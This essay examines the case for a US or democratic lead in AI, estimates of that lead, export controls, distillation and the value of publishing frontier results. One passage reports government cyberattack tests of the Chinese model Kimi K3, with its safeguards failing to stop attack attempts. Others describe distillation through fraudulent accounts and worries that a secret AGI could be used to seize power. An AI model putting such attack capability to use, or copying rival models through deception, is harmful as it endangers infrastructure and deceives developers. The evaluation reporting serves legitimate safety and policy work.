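# The case for a national or Western lead in AI, and whether publishing frontier results makes AI development more transparent

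## The argument, step by step, and the terms it uses

Supporters of a national lead in artificial intelligence (AI) believe that countries and companies are competing to build the most capable AI systems first, and they conclude that a democracy should be ahead. In practice, they mean that the United States and its allies should be ahead of China. The argument has shaped American policy. The AI Action Plan that the White House released in July 2025 begins by placing the country "in a race to achieve global dominance". *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes that line in order to attack it. Some people also argue that the leader should publish its most important results so that everyone else can see how fast the technology is moving.

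The argument concerns frontier models. A model is a computer program that has learned its task from examples (every chatbot runs on one), and frontier models are the most capable ones that exist at a given time, whether or not their makers have released them. Companies often keep their best models internal for a while. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. The company reported in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that the proof came from an internal model much more capable than its GPT-6 Astra.

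### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI development is a race: each developer gains by being first, and so has a reason to trade caution for speed.
2. Someone will be ahead in it.
3. It is better that a democracy, or a coalition of democracies, is ahead.
4. The leader should publish its top results.
5. Publication makes AI development more transparent, so that outsiders can find out and check what a developer is building, how, and with what risks.

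Technology executives did much to bring the race premise to Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, publicly told the new president that America "Must Win the AI War". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had already called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation.

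Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argues in *2028* (2026) that democracies must lead in AI, but warns that the word "race" suggests a finish line where none exists. Arbel and Tokson make the same point but conclude that the race is not worth running. Without a finish line, a national lead is the length of time by which one country's best systems are ahead of a rival's. In May 2026, Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more, and it thinks the right policies could extend that to between 12 and 24 months.

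The United States and China could end up nearly tied in AI, and Anthropic treats this as the outcome to avoid. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, Chinese developers trail by only a few months. The company argues that such close competition would push firms in both countries to release models before testing them properly. It wants democracies to lead because, it argues, the political system of those who build AI will shape the rules for the technology, and because powerful AI could free a repressive state from depending on human enforcers.

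The call for publication rests on other arguments. When OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result, it said it thought it "important to inform the world about the pace of AI progress". The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defends publication at greater length in AI Futures' *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He fears that a few dozen people inside one company would have to judge whether such a system was safe, and that the same small group could use it to seize power.

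### What goes into a frontier model

Whether a leader can publish and stay ahead depends on what the lead consists of. A finished model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs the model on enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to the target. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it without asking its maker.

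Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model, and it comes mainly from specialised chips. Anthropic calls it the most important ingredient and credits it with most of the past gains in capability. Algorithms are the design of the program and the procedure for training it. Anthropic says the two reinforce each other, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and so finds better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips.

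Distillation is a way to copy a model's abilities without its weights. A developer asks an existing model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Developers do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and some do it with a competitor's model. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) conducted more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

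These ingredients spread at very different speeds. A few countries have kept their lead for decades in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson attribute this to the factories, capital and unwritten manufacturing knowledge behind it. Advances in AI spread more easily, through papers, customers' access to models and the hiring of researchers. A single paper may therefore be enough to end a lead that rests on a clever method, whereas one that rests on chips can survive a good deal of publication.

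### Why a lead does not imply publication

Someone can accept the case for a democratic lead in AI without accepting the case for publishing frontier results, or the reverse. Even if AI development is a race, someone will be ahead, and it had better be a democracy, it doesn't follow that the leader should publish. That requires a further claim, that openness is worth more than whatever part of the lead is lost by publishing. Someone who cares mostly about the lead could just as well conclude that the leader should keep quiet. Anthropic goes some way in that direction when it asks Washington to restrict Chinese access to American models and to punish distillation. Kokotajlo wants publication but has given up the idea that safety lies in the "good guys" getting there first, since he expects that even they would be tempted to abuse their power.

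Keeping a lead and publishing results can also conflict. The contest has no end point after which the winner could safely publish everything, so anything the leader publishes is available to rivals who are still competing. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google.

A published result can help a competitor even if the methods stay secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI didn't disclose its methods, but researchers had long wondered whether extra computation during answering would help, and the release showed that it did. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind. Arbel and Tokson treat this as their most significant example. Four months is very short compared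 with a hoped-for lead of 12 to 24 months, but it is also short enough that DeepSeek may well have started before o1 came out, so the dates alone don't establish how much time the release saved. The essayist Gwern applies the same reasoning to states, arguing that a country that builds AGI first and demonstrates it shows every other country that AGI is possible.

Kokotajlo used to share this worry. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government's spies will discover most of what a company would announce. He points to the Manhattan Project, which Stalin knew more about than the US Congress did. His argument is somewhat convincing when the rival is a state with a large intelligence service, but much less so when it is a smaller company, which has no spies and learns from announcements.

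Protecting a lead already conflicts with transparency in practice. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, unusual access to internal data so that it could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Without that evidence, outsiders lacked the means to check a finding about risk.

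### Five levels of disclosure

Disclosure means making something about an AI system known outside the organization that developed it. Its drawbacks and uses depend on what is disclosed, and five kinds of disclosure need to be considered separately.

1. Results, meaning what a system achieved. In six papers dated 4 December 2026 OpenAI presented an internal model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology; the proof-checking program Lean accepted the central theorem, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). Mathematicians get a theorem they can examine, and everyone, rivals included, learns that a machine can now do this.

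2. Safety evaluations and incident reports. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026, and METR, which also saw a private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Regulators and the public learn how a developer judges its own system and what has gone wrong with it. Companies promise very different amounts here: *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored their commitments to share evaluation results at anything from 0% to 77%.

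3. Access to use or study the model. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own, to selected partners only. The partners learn how the model performs on their own problems (Firefox fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025), and outside evaluators with access can test what the developer has said about it. Neither group sees how the developer made it, although anyone with enough access can try distillation.

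4. Research methods and code. Recent examples from the frontier are partial: in October 2026 OpenAI published a batch of mathematical results together with summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the compute and statistics on the problems attempted, as it explained in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. That tells other researchers how the company searched for proofs, which is a different matter from how it trained the model. A full account of training would let experts judge the work and let competitors repeat it. Companies have lately become less forthcoming; *What Carries Forward?* (2026) notes that the 2025 edition of a leading transparency index found renewed declines in disclosure, with lasting gaps on data and compute.

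5. Weights. In the summer of 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which reached the frontier as an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reported amid a loud dispute over whether such releases are wise. Researchers can look inside the model and compare its behaviour with its maker's statements. Competitors get the whole capability at once, and so does anyone who wants to strip out the safeguards.

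The levels are ordered roughly by how much the developer hands over, but a higher level does not include the lower ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders who have only the weights cannot repeat the training, because they lack the data and the code. A company can also release weights while saying little about its safety tests, or describe a method in full without releasing the weights.

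Disclosure can vary in who sees the material as well as in what is released, so there are options between full publication and secrecy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure for research material. A researcher can publish it in full, publish it with redactions, share it only with vetted outsiders, or register that it exists and explain why it must wait. These levels are meant to let others check the evidence for a finding without spreading a dangerous capability. Reports by outside evaluators can also be partly disclosed. One arrangement in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) would let a developer block the findings but require it to disclose that the assessment took place, with its purpose and dates. Kokotajlo's proposal also combines disclosure with restrictions. Companies would publish what their internal systems can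 do and a safety case (a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). They would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access, but keep the weights secure.

### Publicity and transparency

A company can publish a frontier result while disclosing little about the system that produced it. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The model found arrangements that beat the square grid, which most experts had thought close to the best, by a fixed power of *n*. OpenAI published the proof, a companion paper by outside mathematicians, an abridged record of the model's reasoning and several admiring quotations. It described the model only as new, general-purpose and not trained specifically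 for mathematics. It did not disclose the model's name, size, training data, training method or safety tests. Readers could check the proof, but they could not learn from the release how OpenAI had built the model or what else it might do.

Two weeks later, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, criticised companies in general for announcing results by press release or blog post, often without the information that scientists need to evaluate them. OpenAI did supply the proof with its Erdős announcement, so the complaint applies better to judging the model's capability than to checking the result. In August OpenAI followed up with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and the programmer Willison (2026) noticed that the company had not said how many problems it had tried without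 success. Ten solutions in twelve attempts would indicate a much more capable model than ten in a thousand. OpenAI supplied statistics on its attempts with the October release, after consulting an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI. Publishing a count of failures helps outsiders judge the model and gives competitors almost no help in building their own.

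## Whether there is a race, and how far ahead the United States is

The case for a national lead begins with the claim that countries are racing. Two specialists rejected that description in June 2026 on *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?*, a podcast episode from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. One of them, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, said the idea of a race "flattens everything". He said American companies are trying to build AGI, whereas the Chinese government mostly wants to use AI in factories, hospitals, drug research and public offices. He described the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". Chan had told a US congressional committee much the same in April.

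China's published plans fit his account. The AI+ Initiative, Beijing's most comprehensive plan for the technology, doesn't mention AGI, as Transformer points out, and the five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" towards it. The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state project would require. The heads of several Chinese companies say they want AGI, but their companies have far less to spend than American ones. Zhipu AI has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

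Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race, goes further. He calls the story of a race towards a decisive and lasting advantage a "dangerous fiction", Transformer reports, partly because people who believe it may make it come true. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a long passage to the same effect: almost nobody outside the West tells the story in its strong form, many who tell it profit from it, and the race to AGI that does exist is mainly one between American companies. There is an early example from 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. (The Transformer article and Ó hÉigeartaigh don't count as independent voices, since its author wrote a paper on the subject with him.)

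But developers are in a race in the sense of the first premise if they trade caution for speed, even without a finish line or a common goal, and some officials openly recommend that trade. Arbel and Tokson quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that in military AI "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than systems that imperfectly follow human intentions. They fear that such talk creates the race it describes, because each country sees the other's spending as a threat and spends more in response. In September 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, an Associated Press article published by ABC News, described both countries as still racing while voicing their own fears about the technology.

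David Edelman, a former White House official and the other guest on the Brookings podcast, thinks some people on both sides sincerely believe there is a race. He says the idea drives policy more in China than in the United States, where officials use it to justify what they already want. Transformer reports nearly the opposite. The Chinese plans support Transformer's account on AGI, though a government can compete hard over chips and factories without caring about AGI.

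The evidence for a race between companies is much better. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) held that no race to AGI was under way, although most leaders of the big AI companies were calling for one. That claim was hard to defend by the autumn of 2026. OpenAI released two new models in September and Anthropic released another, and Google followed in October. The companies were publicly urging restraint at the time. If the pressure to hurry comes mostly from competitors in the same city, a longer lead over China would remove only part of it.

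The two governments are also competing over several things. Anthropic, which dislikes the word "race", lists four: model capability, adoption at home, sales abroad, and political stability while the economy changes. It considers model capability the most important. Edelman disagrees and thinks that power lies in spreading AI through the economy. Chan expects China to innovate faster in robots and self-driving vehicles because it has both the component makers and the factories in which to use them. Nearly all estimates of the American lead cover only model capability.

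### Scores and months

The simplest measure of the American lead is the difference in test scores. Stanford University's AI Index put the lead at 2.7% in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed", Business Today (2026) reported. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found a gap of 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). These percentages are hard to interpret because two models can score within a few points of each other even when one can do work that the other can't. The percentage alone also doesn't show how long the weaker side would need to catch up.

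Other researchers therefore convert scores into time, by taking a Chinese model's score and finding how much earlier an American model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with an index that combines many tests, and finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The Stanford report, by contrast, has the two countries trading the lead several times since early 2025, so whether China has ever been ahead depends on the test.

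The programmer and author Sebastian Raschka measured how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from the public release of the first proprietary model with an equal or better score to the publication of the open-weight model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Fable 5.1 was released. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag also depends on which date counts as the model's release. Customers could already use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and counting to that date gives about 52 days.

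The lag of open-weight models is only a rough guide to China's lag. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, so among open-weight models China leads by about three months. Anthropic also observes that Chinese companies increasingly keep their best models proprietary, so a comparison that leaves those models out could make China look further behind than it is.

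There is an error in the other direction too. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 tests. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. A likely reason is that developers, deliberately or not, train their models towards tests that everyone can see. If so, public tests somewhat understate how far behind open models are.

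### The government tests of Kimi K3

Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, caused much of the alarm about the American lead. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and compared it to the best American models. It soon ranked third in the world on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In the *South China Morning Post*, Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. (Alibaba, which had just released a strong model of its own, owns the newspaper.)

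A week after the release, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint assessment, which tested only how well the model could carry out cyberattacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In one test, the model had to build a working attack from each of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for such work, which scored 24%. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

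The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times.

The testers called these results preliminary. Because of how K3 was hosted, they could run only some of their tests, and their overall cyber rating for it comes from the V8 test alone. The simulated network had no defenders. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, while K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. For an ordinary criminal, who has to get past the American models' safeguards, the gap in usable ability would therefore be smaller than the gap in scores.

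In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, interprets the joint assessment's scores and trend line to mean that K3 was about six months behind in cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, covers two earlier Chinese models and finds a narrower gap than the six to ten months AISI had measured through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on short tasks, but on the long simulated attack it only matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it involves fewer tests. Still, K3 shows a similar pattern, close to the frontier on general rankings and well behind on long, difficult attacks.

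### Why the estimates differ

McGuire also assessed the lead overall in July, and the China analyst Dan Wang did so in November in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The main estimates in months are below.

| Source | What it compares | American or closed-model lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models since 2023, many tests | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Closed and open-weight models, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
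| Raschka | Closed and open-weight models, December 2026 | 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Closed and open-weight models, private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI | Closed and open-weight models, cyberattacks, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| CFR | McGuire's overall judgement, July 2026 | 6–8 months |
| Freedom Frequency | Dan Wang's overall judgement, November 2026 | 6–9 months |

Some of the spread comes from when the gap is measured. Companies release models in bursts, so the gap jumps whenever a new one appears. ABC News reported that K3 ranked third in the world in July but had dropped to ninth by September, though the model itself had not gotten worse. In October, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. China therefore looked further behind in September than it did a month later.

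A test also stops distinguishing between good models once they all pass it, and researchers then have to replace it with a harder one. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore divides the history of open models into eras and compares the models of each era on the tests that mattered at the time. This is sensible, but it means that a six-month gap in 2023 is not quite comparable to one in 2026.

A bigger problem is that all these figures cover only models that outsiders can test. Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. American companies have stronger systems than they sell. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model. If American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese ones do, the lead inside the laboratories is longer than the public one. But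 Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, and outsiders know very little about them. Edelman said he didn't know how long the American lead was, and that the answer depends on whom you ask: "Three months, six months, 18 months."

Most of the evidence is consistent with a US lead of three to nine months in released models, and the upper half of that range seems more plausible for long, hard tasks. This is well short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for.

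### What the lead rests on

Dan Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China and says that the gap is widening. According to an analysis of production plans that Anthropic cites, Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total processing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Anthropic also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its export controls, the rules that forbid the sale of the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China.

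Anthropic has a stake in these numbers, since it competes with cheaper Chinese models and is asking the government for measures that would hold those competitors back. Treating Huawei's 4% output as a national gap of 25 to one, far more than Dan Wang's seven to one, would also overstate the American lead. Nvidia sells its chips around the world, China has other sources of computing power besides Huawei's new chips, and Chinese companies use many American chips, legally or otherwise. The 11-to-one estimate depends on a policy that Washington has yet to adopt.

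The United States is also far ahead in the money available to buy chips. According to Caixin Global (2026), the Stanford report put private American investment in AI at $285.9 billion. Chan expects American companies to spend at least a trillion dollars on data centres and computing equipment in 2027. Edelman thinks the spare cash of Nvidia, Apple, Google and Amazon probably exceeds what the Chinese state could raise for the same purpose.

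The money and chips in turn attract researchers. Dan Wang writes that many Chinese researchers move to the United States for higher pay and the chance to run bigger experiments. Edelman regards talent as a major reason to bet on the United States but warns that the country could squander it.

China has the advantage in electricity, having added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020 while the United States added about 200. Dan Wang thinks China would have almost every other advantage if it solved its chip shortage. He used to expect China to win in the long run for that reason, but he has changed his mind over the past year, partly because of the chip shortage and partly because Chinese entrepreneurs have to fear their own government.

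### Smuggling, rented chips and distillation

Chinese companies have found ways around the export controls. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing advanced chips to China. Renting chips is easier still, because American law covers their sale but not their remote use. Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic cites. The White House says Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. McGuire concludes that China is becoming more dependent on American technology as it tries to keep up. K3 is too large for an ordinary computer, and almost all the chips that can run it come from American companies.

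Distillation narrows the lead in a different way, by saving a company much of the cost of working out how to train a model. McGuire notes that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and writes in a similar style, which suggests that Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers. He adds that distillation can replace only part of the training, and that a company still needs chips for the rest. Distillation may also leave gaps in what a model can do, because a model that learns from another's answers can't learn much from requests that the other refuses. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that distillation could explain why K3 did so badly at cyberattacks.

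It is unclear how much of China's progress comes from copying. In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models (distillation), but analysts told Osmonbekov (2026), for *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*, that this was not the only reason the gap was shrinking. Moonshot attributes K3's progress to original changes in the model's design and training. American companies and agencies then strengthened their defences against distillation, and for about two months no Chinese company released a major model. Many people took this pause as proof that the Chinese companies had depended on copying.

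Moonshot's K3.1 Pro came out in October, after a two-month lull in Chinese releases. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) presents it as the clearest counterexample to the claim that Chinese models owe everything to distillation. The model is good evidence that they don't owe everything to it, but it doesn't settle how much distillation contributed, because Moonshot could have collected answers from American models before the defences were in place. A month later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, still reported that chip controls and the crackdown on distillation could together leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. The next few Chinese releases will be a better test of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation.

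### Whether export controls backfire

Critics argue that the controls help China in the long run. Nvidia, which loses sales because of them, calls them "misguided", and David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, argued that it was better to have Chinese AI running on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own. Chan, who has no such stake, partly agrees. He says the controls slow Chinese companies now by making it harder to train very large models, but have also pushed China to try to reproduce the entire chip industry at home, from the chemicals to the design software. He believes no single country has ever done this. Chinese engineers are linking many weaker chips together and looking for manufacturing methods that avoid the machines they can't buy. Edelman wonders whether Beijing would have paid for all this without American pressure.

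Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began, and that Chinese executives name the shortage of chips as their main constraint. The first point is fair, though the controls can still increase an existing effort. The second is evidence that the controls are hurting Chinese companies now, which Chan doesn't dispute. Dan Wang expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to the best American ones, and Chan doubts that they will ever match Nvidia's chip for chip. A Chinese chip industry that catches up in the late 2030s is a small drawback of the controls for someone who cares about the lead in 2028, but a much larger one for someone who expects the competition to go on indefinitely, as Anthropic says it will.

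Efficiency could matter sooner. A company with few chips has a strong reason to get more out of each one. In the British institute's tests on the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 for about $46 a run instead of $85. Those figures are based on list prices, which may not reflect the real cost of the computing. Edelman warns that the competition would change if a breakthrough cut the energy needed to run a model to 1% of the American level.

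Anthropic responds that the side with more compute should also find more of the efficient methods. American and Chinese companies can also copy efficient methods from each other. Arbel and Tokson note that after DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had done it. An American company that copies a Chinese method can run it on many more chips.

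## Why a lead by democracies is said to be better

Two people from the American AI industry gave the case for a democratic lead its present form in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had just left OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays with a chapter called "The free world must prevail". He expected AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, soon afterwards, and he feared that a dictatorship might get there first. That October, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a strategy he called the "entente".

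In an entente, a coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI, scales up quickly, and keeps chips and chipmaking machines away from its adversaries. It then uses its military superiority as a threat, and offers to share the benefits of AI with countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accept, the holdouts become isolated, until they too are better off no longer competing. Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

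He took the name from a paper that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, was about to publish. RAND has since published quite different advice. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, and it is explicitly not a strategy for winning the race.

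In June 2026 Amodei proposed more detailed rules for the coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would keep their sovereignty but share chips freely with each other, coordinate their safety regulations, defend each other against AI attacks, and renounce AI-powered repression at home. Less democratic countries could join once they met the standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would. A month earlier, in *2028*, Anthropic had described the result it hoped for, in which China can't match what American companies release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

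According to these texts, a lead would protect people from conquest and automated repression, let democracies write the rules, leave time for safety work, and give the leader bargaining power. A lead could bring some of these benefits without the others. For example, a lead of a few months might let a country set technical standards without giving it any military advantage.

### Conquest and repression

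Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the difference to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligent systems to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years in AI would give as large a military advantage as the coalition had over Iraq.

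He thinks even nuclear weapons wouldn't save the weaker side, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable its missiles. Amodei is less certain, but writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that too much is at stake to rely on nuclear deterrence.

The comparison with Iraq depends almost entirely on how much AI speeds up military research. If AI made it twice as fast instead of ten times, a two-year lead would be worth four years, and few people would expect four years to decide a war between great powers. New weapons also have to be built and tested, which takes time however clever the designers are. Aschenbrenner acknowledges such frictions but doesn't think they change the conclusion. However, supporters of the entente don't need as large an advantage as he claims. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (2025) points out that Amodei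 writes of "robust military superiority", which is much weaker than the ability to dominate the world.

The argument about repression depends less on speed. Amodei fears that AI could replace police and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders, and read everyone's communications to list dissenters and tailor propaganda to each citizen. Aschenbrenner adds that a robot police force programmed to obey one man would never join a coup, so the regime could last indefinitely. A balance of power between countries wouldn't prevent this, because several states with equally good AI could deter each other from attacking while each crushed all opposition at home.

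Anthropic bases these fears on what the Chinese state already does. Its security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and intercepted communications to control the population of Xinjiang, and its army is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic also points out that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws it found. This is good evidence that the Chinese government would use better AI for repression and espionage, but the claim that AI can make a regime permanent is much more speculative.

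A lead would do much more for people in the leading countries than for the Chinese, who Amodei says are likely to suffer most. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome inside China. If China trailed by two years in 2028, it would still have models about as good as the best of 2026, which are probably good enough for a great deal of surveillance. Amodei wants the coalition to contain autocracies and limit their abuses, but he says little about how it would limit abuses inside a country with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner would even promise Beijing not to interfere in its affairs as part of a settlement.

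### When democracies abuse AI

Democratic governments could use the same tools against their own citizens. A critic in *Current Affairs*, an American magazine, accuses Amodei of a "shockingly simplistic view of international relations", in which good democracies must stop bad autocracies. The critic says the practical result is to arm the US government, which has recently invaded one country and tried to starve another into submission.

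Amodei accepts that democracies could also abuse powerful AI. He ranks them second among those who might do so, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of undemocratic countries with large data centres (third) and AI companies, including his own (fourth). He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. Democracies have laws and customs that stop them from turning their armies on their own people, but these safeguards work partly because many people have to cooperate, and an army of drones might need only a handful of operators. He adds that some democracies are already letting their safeguards erode.

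Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries. He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda directed at a country's own people. He doesn't rule out fully autonomous weapons or AI advice on strategy, since both have legitimate uses, but he wants close oversight of them. By June he had turned some of this into proposals for American law. He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk for analysis. He would also make the government answerable to courts and legislatures for its autonomous weapons, perhaps by giving judges an off switch, and give people facing government action a right to AI as capable as the government's.

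These limits would make a democratic lead much safer, but they don't exist yet. Amodei proposes them as new laws because the current ones don't cover what AI makes possible. He notes, for example, that it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation held in public, and that this has been impractical only because of the labour needed to listen to the recordings. A government that gained a large lead before it accepted such limits would have little reason to accept them afterwards. So far, the US government has moved faster on chips than on limits to its own power.

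Elections, courts and a free press make abuse easier to discover and reverse. Aschenbrenner says he favours democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and so wants institutions that can correct their mistakes. But the same reasoning counts against an "eternal 1991", in which one coalition has permanent superiority, because people outside the coalition would have no means of correcting its mistakes.

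### Who writes the rules

Anthropic predicts that the leader's political system will shape the rules, partly because countries come to depend on whoever supplies their models and data centres. In the scenario it wants to avoid, Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across much of the developing world, offering models that are second-best but cheap, and Beijing gains influence over the countries that use them.

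Some evidence suggests that models reflect the politics of their country of origin. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models in 2025 and found that they repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, 2025). But when CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it found heavy censorship in Chinese and comparatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. Beijing's rules apparently affect the answers Chinese readers get much more than those foreigners get. Foreign users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove any remaining censorship.

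In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Toda Peace Institute, 2026), Ryan agrees with Amodei that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but objects to leaving the international rules to a closed group. An engineered disease or an AI system out of control would not stop at the coalition's borders. Rules against such dangers require checks that rivals are keeping their word, and inspectors have to go where the danger is, which may well be outside the coalition. The rules also need legitimacy, and countries are more likely to obey rules they helped write. Ryan notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak hospitals and poor computer security and so would suffer most from an attack.

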